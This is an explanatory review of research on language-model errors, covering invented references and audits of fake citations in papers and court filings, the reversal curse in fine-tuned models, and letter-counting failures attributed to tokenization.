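Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web links. They counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, ten systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, although a real page that has gone offline would also count as invented if the archive never saved it.

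Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works. The share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%; for GPT-5.1, it had been 16%. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, also used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) used guidelines for orthopedic surgeons to test ChatGPT-5, which invented 195 of 2,736 references. This result is hard to compare with the others in the table because the studies count different things, so the table does not show a trend over time.

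| Study | Models | Web search | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Probably off | Work does not exist | 55%, 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13, mostly from 2025 | On in half of runs | Title cannot be traced | 14% to 95% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, from 2023 to 2026 | Off | Title cannot be traced | 10% to 98%; 35% for 2026 models |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 free ChatGPT defaults | Unclear | Case does not exist or has the wrong name | About 25%, then 1.2%, then 6.6% |
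| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Unclear | Invented reference | 7% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 3 | On | Invented detail of a real paper | 1.8% of details |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 | On | Dead link with no archived copy | 3% to 13% |

Models in 2026 still invent references when they have to answer from memory. Search and automatic checks help a great deal. Relying on them hardly counts as hiding a gap in understanding, since people look up references too, and nobody thinks they misunderstand the literature because of it.

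### Audits of published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which collects published biomedical articles.

A program looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic references, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54% of the references unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced that number further.

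An unmatched reference need not be a fake. It may be a badly formatted entry or an obscure book that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to judge individual references. The unmatched rate had been roughly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they took that level as the normal background and counted only the excess:

invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

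If 1% of references were unmatched before and 1.4% are unmatched now, the estimate is 0.4%. This assumes the rate of unmatched references would have stayed flat without language models. The excess is larger in fields and individual papers whose wording shows more signs of AI-assisted writing, which gives the assumption some support.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, compared with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025. This figure is less precise than it looks because the data stop in August and the researchers assumed that the trend continued to December.

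Most of the growth came from papers with a few fakes among many real references. The authors named in fake references are less likely to exist than those named in real ones, and those who do exist have published 69% more than authors named in comparable real references. One would expect this if a model fills the author slot with names it has seen often.

Existing checks catch few of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived peer review and editing. (The two percentages come from different archives, so multiplying them would not give an overall survival rate.)

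Maxim Topaz and four co-authors published another audit, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch, the share of papers with at least one invented reference was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch also reports a "12-fold" increase, but the per-paper rates imply a factor of about ten.

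The two audits show the same trend but very different levels. The Lancet audit found 4,046 invented references in a little over three years, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). (Retraction Watch prints 4,406, perhaps with two digits swapped.) Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The methods probably explain much of the gap. In their later study, Topaz and colleagues say the references they had flagged had made-up titles and identifiers that led to unrelated papers, so their check could have missed fakes without any identifier.

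The Lancet audit also used AI to separate fake citations from sloppily formatted ones. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about how this worked.

Smaller audits with manual checks found similar results. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Nature's news team used an AI tool to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious they looked, then checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that did not seem to exist. If the full sample was representative, over 110,000 publications from that year would be affected. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, all of them in seven publications.

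By June 2026, Liu and colleagues had identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations by combining their own search with other collections. The number grows every year, among lawyers as well as people who represent themselves. This running total is the only figure available for courts, and nobody knows how many filings contain invented citations that no one noticed.

### Why more fakes need not mean worse models

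These counts are easy to misread as measurements of the models. Zhao and colleagues themselves remark that invented references kept increasing "despite concurrent advances in reasoning models", and a reader could conclude that the advances did nothing. But the number of fakes in print depends on people as well as on models:

invented share of references = share supplied by models × error rate of those models × share of errors that nobody catches

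Suppose that in one year models supply 10% of all references, invent 4% of those, and half of the fakes get through. Two years later the error rate has halved, but models supply four times as many references:

10% × 4% × 50% = 0.2%

40% × 2% × 50% = 0.4%

The models are twice as good and the literature contains twice as many fakes.

The formula also shows why one cannot work out from an audit alone how often models invent references. If half of all fakes are caught, the 0.39% on arXiv could mean that models supplied 2% of references and invented 39% of those, or that they supplied 78% and invented 1% of those.

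The use of language models has grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing, though some of these may have used AI only to polish prose, not to find sources. Invented citations began to rise most steeply in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when AI search and research assistants made it easy to produce a whole list of references. If so, search may have lowered the error rate per reference but increased the number of invented citations, because many more people began to rely on models for references.

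Many researchers and reviewers also fail to check references thoroughly. Xu and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 94 researchers, of whom 41.5% admitted pasting in references without checking them. Among those who review papers, 76.7% did not inspect reference lists thoroughly. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, learned from an automatic alert that a dentistry journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the wrong journal and an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dentistry paper said that ChatGPT had suggested sources, that the authors had verified them all, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

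Document length also matters when an audit counts papers or filings rather than references. If a brief has 15 citations and errors are independent, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.988¹⁵, or about 17%, at GPT-4o's best rate of 1.2% per citation. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.6%, it is about 64%. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document, so the number of affected briefs can rise even when the rate per citation does not.

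None of this shows that the models improved. The legal results suggest that some got worse for a while, and both factors may have contributed to the growing number of court cases. But only tests of the models, not the audits, can support the premise that the error persists in better models, and those tests show large differences between models.

### Citation errors before ChatGPT

The argument from errors also needs a comparison with people. Part of that comparison comes from the years before 2023, when citation errors were common. Xu and colleagues cite older research on wrong names, years and page numbers, and an estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of their references from other papers without consulting the original. When Liu and colleagues had an AI agent check legal briefs from before language models, it found mistakes that the human authors had missed, such as "216 F.3d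 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659".

References to works that nobody can find also predate ChatGPT. A paper at a computer security conference in 2022 cited a system called Heimdallr and named the proceedings where it had supposedly been described. Xu and colleagues searched those proceedings and found no such paper. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up case citation in a federal court in Puerto Rico in 2009.

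It is harder to say how often people invented references outright. Zhao and colleagues found that the background rate they subtract consists mostly of formatting problems and works that databases do not list, so it gives only an upper limit on human invention. Even before the Google Scholar search, only 1.54% of references from all years together were unmatched, so the rate of outright invention by people must have been well below that.

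People who know a field rarely make up a paper in it, so by the odds formula for the argument from errors, an invented reference would count heavily against understanding if people and models worked under the same conditions. But people write references with the paper or a database in front of them, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked the models for a title, authors, journal, year and identifier from memory. Few biologists could do that for an arbitrary passage. As with unknown birthdays, the main difference is that biologists would usually say they couldn't, whereas most of the 26 models never declined a request.

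### Real sources that do not support the claim

An author can also cite a real paper or court decision for something it does not say. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's summary of their study, lists this as a separate category from invented cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers and inexact quotations. In one of their examples, a defamation case in Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited a real decision for a rule about what plaintiffs must prove, but the decision contains no such rule.

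Citing a real source for a claim it does not make comes closer to the stochastic parrots view's concern than inventing a source, because the model gets the form of the citation right but not the meaning. A writer can look up whether a case exists, but someone has to read the decision to know what it supports.

Zhao and colleagues say miscited real sources are more common than invented ones and harder to detect, but they did not count the miscited sources. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". He also told Nature that inaccurate descriptions of sources were a problem before generative AI. People who understand their field regularly make this error, so it is weaker evidence about understanding than it first appears.

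It is unclear whether this kind of error has fallen as much as the first, because nobody seems to have measured it in the same way across several generations of models. Topaz and colleagues did not assess whether the real papers supported the passages, and Rao and colleagues tested whether links worked, not what the pages contained. There is some reason to expect slower progress, because search engines and automatic checks mainly address whether a source exists.

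AI systems can find some of these errors themselves. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in real legal briefs, added false case summaries written by language models, and let GPT-5 search legal databases to check for errors. It caught 83% of the misrepresented cases. It caught 84% of all errors, but its combined score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

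## Training experiments on reversing a learned fact

Invented birthdays and citations mostly involve facts that a model never learned well, whereas the reversal curse affects facts that it has learned. After training on "A is B", a model can answer questions that give A and ask for B, but it often fails when a question gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their example, a model trained on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to answer who the first woman in space was.

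Researchers can study this failure unusually well, because they can decide exactly which sentences a model reads and in which order.

### Invented people

The main experiment used fictitious people, so no model could have seen them in earlier training. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, that is, trained it further on a small, specialized set of texts. For 30 of the people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30, the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. A third group of people appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed.

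The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions about the first two groups:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.)

A model could score zero and still have learned an association too weak to produce the right answer. So the researchers gave the models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the random name was slightly more probable. The largest model did no better than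 the smallest. Different training settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents and a different model family, Llama, did not help either.

In a control experiment, the researchers put the fact in the prompt along with three worked examples. Every GPT-3 model then reversed it with 100% accuracy, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of the two directions. So a model could reverse "A is B" when the sentence was in the prompt, but not when it had learned the sentence in training. Some weaker models fail even with the fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2 a sentence about a father and son and had it complete the reverse, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name.

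Gary Marcus welcomed the paper in his newsletter in September 2023, saying it seriously undermined large language models. He connected it to his argument, made since the 1990s, that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training examples. The fine-tuning results support that argument, but the control shows that the failure is narrower than an inability to reverse statements.

### Celebrities and their parents

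Berglund and colleagues also tested facts that GPT-4 had learned in its ordinary training. They took 1,000 celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

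The two percentages have different denominators. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already gotten right in the other direction, so the like-for-like comparison is 100% against 33%. The researchers also scored the reverse questions generously. They asked each one ten times and counted it as a success if at least one answer was correct.

This test is still weaker evidence than the one with invented people, and Berglund and colleagues call its conclusions tentative. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, but they suspect that it rarely mentioned the parent before the celebrity. They also considered whether GPT-4 refused some questions because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

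### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

Training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" adjusts a model's parameters to make the description more probable after the name. The model has to predict the name before it reaches the description, in this case with no preceding text, so training never rewards it for producing "Daphne Barrington" after the film's title.

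Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically. In their simplest case, a model is a table of scores Θ, in which the entry Θ_AB is the score for token B coming right after token A. The model turns the scores into probabilities:

p(B | A) = exp(Θ_AB) / Σ_v exp(Θ_Av)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the probability depends only on row A of the table. Training on "A, then B" raises Θ_AB and lowers the other scores in that row. The reverse question depends on row B, which does not change.

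Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and every score starts at zero, so each token has a probability of 0.1%. If training raises Θ_AB to 10 and the other scores stay near zero, the probability of B after A rises to about 96%. The probability of A after B is still 0.1%.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They assumed three-token sentences and scores that start at zero. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the direction the model trains on but never exceeds 1/M in the other direction, where M is the size of the vocabulary. This holds even if the model also trains on many other pairs in both directions. They then trained 24-layer networks on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. The networks learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did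 no better than chance on the missing directions.

This problem does not arise when the fact is in the prompt, because the model can answer without a new association in its parameters. A transformer can attend to any earlier token in its input, so it can find B and copy the name beside it, whichever came first.

One possible remedy is to train every association in both directions, though Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". To reverse "Tom is the parent of John", a model has to change "parent" to "child" as well as swap the names.

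### Names and the people they refer to

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found an ordinary transformer that can learn to reverse facts, although the proof might suggest that none can. They gave each person and each relation its own single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained standard transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested the missing directions. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

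When Wang and Sun gave people two-token names, similar to a first and last name, instead of symbols, accuracy fell to 0.0% regardless of the network's depth.

Wang and Sun succeeded with single symbols, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues found failures even though their main experiments also used one token per entity. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Wang and Sun trained on at least 2,500 entities for three million steps. The proof also treats the score for each pair of tokens as a separate number. In a real transformer, many facts share the same parameters, so learning one fact can affect others.

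Wang and Sun attribute the curse to the binding problem, a long-standing question about how a brain or a neural network combines scattered information into a single concept. They suggest two causes, the first of which is that the model represents the same person inconsistently. A transformer represents a person in its lower layers when their name is in the input and in its upper layers when it is about to output the name, and nothing in training makes the two representations match. The model may therefore fail to connect Mary Stone in the input with Mary Stone as an output.

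The second suggested cause is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. If a and b are the model's representations of two people, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are, η is the step size, and α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce inside the network. The first term moves a in the direction that improves predictions about that person. The second term adds part of the update for b, and it is zero only if the two patterns do not overlap. Similar names are likely to produce overlapping patterns.

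To test this account, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the representation of the next concept instead of the next token. It learned to reverse facts, though less well when it had more layers or when more people shared a first or last name. A memory layer that kept different names apart improved the results considerably, but it did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle.

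Wang and Sun acknowledge that the design has major drawbacks. The builder has to know in advance where in the network the concepts will form. The memory layer also relies on each name belonging to exactly one concept, so it would hinder learning about a person with two names. The work is good evidence about what could cause the curse, but nobody has shown that the same two problems cause it in a commercial model.

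### Remedies that change the training

The most direct remedy is to supply text in the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names left intact. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. However, because the model processes each document twice, it gets through half as much new text with that computation. Golovneva and colleagues say that collecting more ordinary text is not enough, because most facts appear so rarely that even the whole internet may not contain them in both orders. Other researchers rearrange segments of each sentence, which can also distort the language the model learns.

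*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a less demanding method. It adds statements to the training data such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which are true of any married woman and don't identify her husband. In a test with 100 randomly matched couples, reversal accuracy rose from zero to nearly 50%.

Developers can also change what the model has to predict. In masked training, they hide words anywhere in a sentence, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. If they hide the name, the model has to predict it from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

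Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, identified which part of masked training helps models reverse a learned fact. They compared ordinary masked training with a version for next-token models, in which a copy of the sentence with some words hidden comes before the full sentence. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source entity, which is the A in "A is B" and the answer to the reverse question.

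| Test | Masked training | Next-token training with masked copies | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So reading a sentence from both sides helps only if training also requires the model to produce the source. Even then, hiding only the source did not work reliably in masked training on the artificial facts. The model also had to be trained to predict the target, B.

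Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the successful models had stored a single fact they could use in both directions. The internal state for "A is B" remained far from the state for its reverse, and a simple classifier detected no distinctive, consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the two directions as separate entries, though this analysis could not rule out a more complicated connection between them.

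### Inverse relations and reversed word order

Reversing a fact can mean inverting the relation or recalling the two names in the opposite order, and the standard tests often combine these. Suppose a model is trained on "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", it must treat *son* as the inverse of *father*, but it still retrieves B from A, as in training. To answer "Who is the father of B?", it must retrieve A from B.

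Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the effect of inverting a relation from the effect of reversing the order of the text. They trained small models from scratch on artificial families. Some families appeared with both the original and the inverse relation, while the test families appeared with only one. Under suitable training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions about the missing inverse relation when the order matched the training text. With enough examples, they could also apply the relation to new people introduced in the prompt. Accuracy dropped substantially when the order was reversed. A diffusion model, which does not have to write from left to right, did not show this failure.

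The models had therefore learned how "father" and "son" relate well enough to draw the right conclusion about unfamiliar people. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that word order causes most of the failure. They used small models and artificial families, but the result is consistent with the GPT-3 control, in which models could reverse a fact given in the prompt.

### Where the failure stands in 2026

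Newer models still show the reversal curse when they learn new facts through fine-tuning. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from the 2023 study. The model also practiced writing random names from the list, so that every name had appeared as an output. It still failed to reverse the facts, even with 16 attempts per question. This supports the finding that producing a name during training is not enough for a model to reverse a fact about it.

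Written reasoning helps, mostly by letting the model avoid the reversal. Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model to reason in writing before answering, rewarding correct answers. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one invented person after another, along with what each was known for, and rejected those who did not fit. Each check goes from name to description, the direction the model had learned. The method fails if the model does not recall the right name or recalls a description incorrectly, and accuracy on a single attempt remained low. Putting all the facts in the prompt worked much better.

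The gap is smaller for well-known facts, which a model has often read in more than one form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it. Without written reasoning, all but one of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of its stored facts and reverse questions about 74%. Reasoning improved both of GPT-5's results and reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two.

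This gap is much narrower than GPT-4's on celebrities, but the two tests are not comparable. GPT-4 had to identify a famous person from an often obscure parent, while Calderon and colleagues used a wide range of facts. Repeating the celebrity questions would also be less informative now, because every article that repeats GPT-4's answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer puts her name and her son's into the text that later models may train on. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses that answer as its example.

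Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers. They conclude that the models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Alternatively, the models may have used only the direction they learned. A multiple-choice question includes the correct A among its options, so a model can check whether each option leads to B, as in the reasoning about the Kraken.

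Search should remove most of the remaining problem, since a search engine can find the relevant page from either name and its text then goes into the prompt. Neither Chaudhry and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues tested this. As of late 2026, the curse is therefore mainly a limit on what a model can recall from its parameters, especially new or rarely mentioned facts.

### Backward recall in people

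People also remember some things better in one direction. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forward than backward, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall material in reverse order. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the material's visual and spatial features affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two may depend on different processes. Berglund and colleagues also mention research in which other primates often failed to transfer what they had learned in one order to the reverse order.

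The comparison with people has limits. Reciting a sequence backward requires reconstructing the position of every item, whereas naming the first woman in space requires only one association. The effect is also smaller in people, who are slower or less accurate in reverse. The fine-tuned GPT-3 models showed no trace of the association in reverse, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect that stark.

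People may have an advantage because they can remember reading a sentence and then reason about it, much as a model can reason about a fact in its prompt. The fairest comparison would be with someone who has forgotten reading the sentence and remembers only the association. Many film fans who once read the name of Tom Cruise's mother would not recognize it on its own a year later, so the celebrity test is weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than the test with invented people.

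### A limit on storage or a lack of logic

Most of the evidence points to a limit on how models store facts. Even GPT-3 could infer "B is A" when its prompt contained "A is B", which a system that did not grasp the implication should fail to do. The small models trained on artificial families also learned inverse relations and failed mainly when the order changed.

Berglund and colleagues give a good reason not to dismiss the logical failure altogether. Ordinary text often states a fact in both orders, so a model that learned well from it would become more likely to predict "B is A" after training on "A is B". GPT-3 did not do this at any size. The models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but not when they learned "A is B" only in training, which is a real failure to generalize, as Marcus argued.

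The reversal curse is better evidence than invented citations that errors come from the way models learn to predict text, because researchers have traced it to that process. It is much weaker evidence that models make these errors because they lack access to meaning. Masked models can reverse facts, yet they also learn from text alone, so by Bender and Koller's definition they have no more access to meaning than GPT-3 does. The two kinds of model differ in which words they have to predict.

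A defender of the stochastic parrots view can reply that the masked models seem to store two associations between strings of words, whereas a person who knows who directed a film has one piece of knowledge that works in both directions. This reasonably describes what Coda-Forno and colleagues found. But Wang and Sun's standard transformers learned to reverse facts when each person was represented by a single symbol, while still predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The obstacle in their experiments was getting from a name to the person it refers to. That problem is closer to the concerns of the stochastic parrots view than word order is, but it is not a limit on prediction itself.

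## Counting letters in words

Another well-known error, miscounting the letters in a word, seems to come from the form in which a language model receives text. The standard example is the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" In 2024, leading chatbots often answered two instead of three.

### The strawberry and blueberry questions

The question had spread widely by August 2024. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, legoktm (2024) discussed a viral exchange in which ChatGPT answered two and repeated the answer when the user asked if it was sure. The user then asked about "straw" and "berry" separately. ChatGPT found one r in the first and two in the second and added them to get three, but wrote that the combined word still had only two. By the end of the month, TechCrunch and Inc. had run articles on the question, and the linguistics blog Language Log collected them in *AIs on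 Rs in "strawberry"* (2024).

OpenAI was then developing a reasoning model under the code name Strawberry. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said in a post that the name was a coincidence (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI released the model as o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* (Liang, 2024) reports that it gave the right answer. Two weeks later, GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, was still answering "two", according to Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024).

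Letter counting drew attention again when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described it as a single system that chooses between answering quickly and thinking for longer. That evening, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted an exchange in which GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. Sherwood News (2025) reported his post and another user's request for all the US states with an r in their names. GPT-5's list included Indiana and Illinois.

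Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the component that chooses between quick and slow answers had been broken at launch. In a post on his blog, minimaxir (2025), Max Woolf tested whether that explained the errors by sending the question directly to ten models. On "strawberry", with 100 attempts per model, only Gemini 2.5 Flash made any mistakes. On "blueberry", with 274 attempts, most models made none, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. So the broken component was not the only cause of the errors, and not every language model makes them.

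Some of GPT-5 Chat's answers began with "three", spelled the word out and corrected the count to two. Others listed three places where b supposedly occurs, one of them in the misspelling "blueberrby", and ended with a green check mark. These answers support the stochastic parrots view better than a miscount alone does, because they are laid out like a check but don't check anything. The same is true of the 2024 exchange, since a person who had just added one and two would not then say that the whole word has two r's.

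### Tokens instead of letters

The usual explanation for the miscounts is that a model receives tokens, not letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains the strawberry error this way. GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives only their identification numbers, which Liang gives as 496, 675 and 15717. The number 15717 does not indicate that "berry" has two r's.

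If this explanation is right, the error is weak evidence about whether a model understands meaning. A four-year-old who can't yet spell still knows what a strawberry is. Letters are also part of what Bender and Koller call form, the one thing they grant that a language model has access to, so a model that miscounts letters is missing information about form.

But a model could make up for the missing letters by learning how each token is spelled. "Str" contains one r, "aw" contains none and "berry" contains two, so the model would only have to add 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states this as a general result. If a word consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, and #ₐ(z) is the number of times the letter a appears in token z, then

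#ₐ(word) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

The proof relies on the fact that every letter of a word belongs to exactly one token. A vocabulary is also finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts for every token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a table with 26 letter counts for each would have 2.6 million entries, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Tokens therefore do not make exact counting impossible. Boman's result does not show that training produces a model that counts this way, and he reports no experiments.

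Learning spellings is hard for a model because the same word can reach it as many different tokens. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list variants of "strawberry" with capitals, a leading space or a punctuation mark in front. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for these variants, and a model has to learn that they all spell the same word. Models still learn much of this. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found information about a word's letters inside all 16 models it examined.

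Woolf also objects that the token explanation cannot account for some of GPT-5's wrong answers. Healy had typed "blueberry" in several formats, and GPT-5 still counted three b's, even in formats that gave each letter its own token.

### What makes a word hard to count

Rabe and colleagues tested how much the missing letters matter by training pairs of small models on the same text in the same order. An ordinary model starts from a learned list of numbers for each token. In one model of each pair, the researchers mixed in numbers that represent the token's characters and their positions. They then asked the largest pair, with just under a billion parameters each, about words of four to ten letters:

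| Task | Ordinary model | Model with spelling information |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Spell a word backward | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two models differed only in whether they had the spelling information, so its absence must cause some of the errors. But the model that had it still got almost three-quarters of the counts wrong. Because these models are very small, the result is better evidence of what kinds of causes produce the errors than of how much those causes matter in a commercial chatbot.

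Studies of larger models disagree about how much tokens matter. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text and tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, all without reasoning training. The best model, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89.45% of the time, but correctly gave the position of a letter's first occurrence only 64.65% of the time and its last occurrence 63.14% of the time.

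Uzan and Pinter then calculated the correlation between correct counts and several properties of the word. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a perfectly straight line as the property increases, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Property of the word | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times the letter appears | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Length of the word | −0.10 | −0.21 |
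| Average letters per token | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Number of tokens | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a property accounts for. For GPT-4o, the number of times the letter appears accounts for about 12% of the variation in whether the count was right, and the number of tokens accounts for almost none. On questions about position, GPT-4o's accuracy was instead most closely related to the length of the token that contained the letter, and longer tokens went with more errors.

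Larni, Nahed and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about tokens in *SyntaxBench* (October 2026). They asked eight models with publicly available parameters how many characters a word has. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that are a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. The two sets of models differed, so the gap between 46.2% and 75% does not measure the effect of reasoning alone. Gemma 4 31B, for example, received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted 11 letters instead of ten.

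The two studies used different tasks and models. Counting the r's in a word requires information about which letters each token contains, while finding the word's length requires only the length of each token but involves adding larger numbers. Uzan and Pinter tested GPT-4o and other large models of its time, and Larni and colleagues tested newer models with at most 32 billion parameters.

The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much spelling is missing from the input. All nine letters of "blueberry" would be hidden if the word were a single token, but none would be if it were nine tokens. For a word of a given length, more tokens should make counting easier. But longer words usually have more tokens, and their letters are harder to count for other reasons. These two effects may partly cancel out in the CharBench results, which would produce a correlation near zero even if tokenization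 affected counting.

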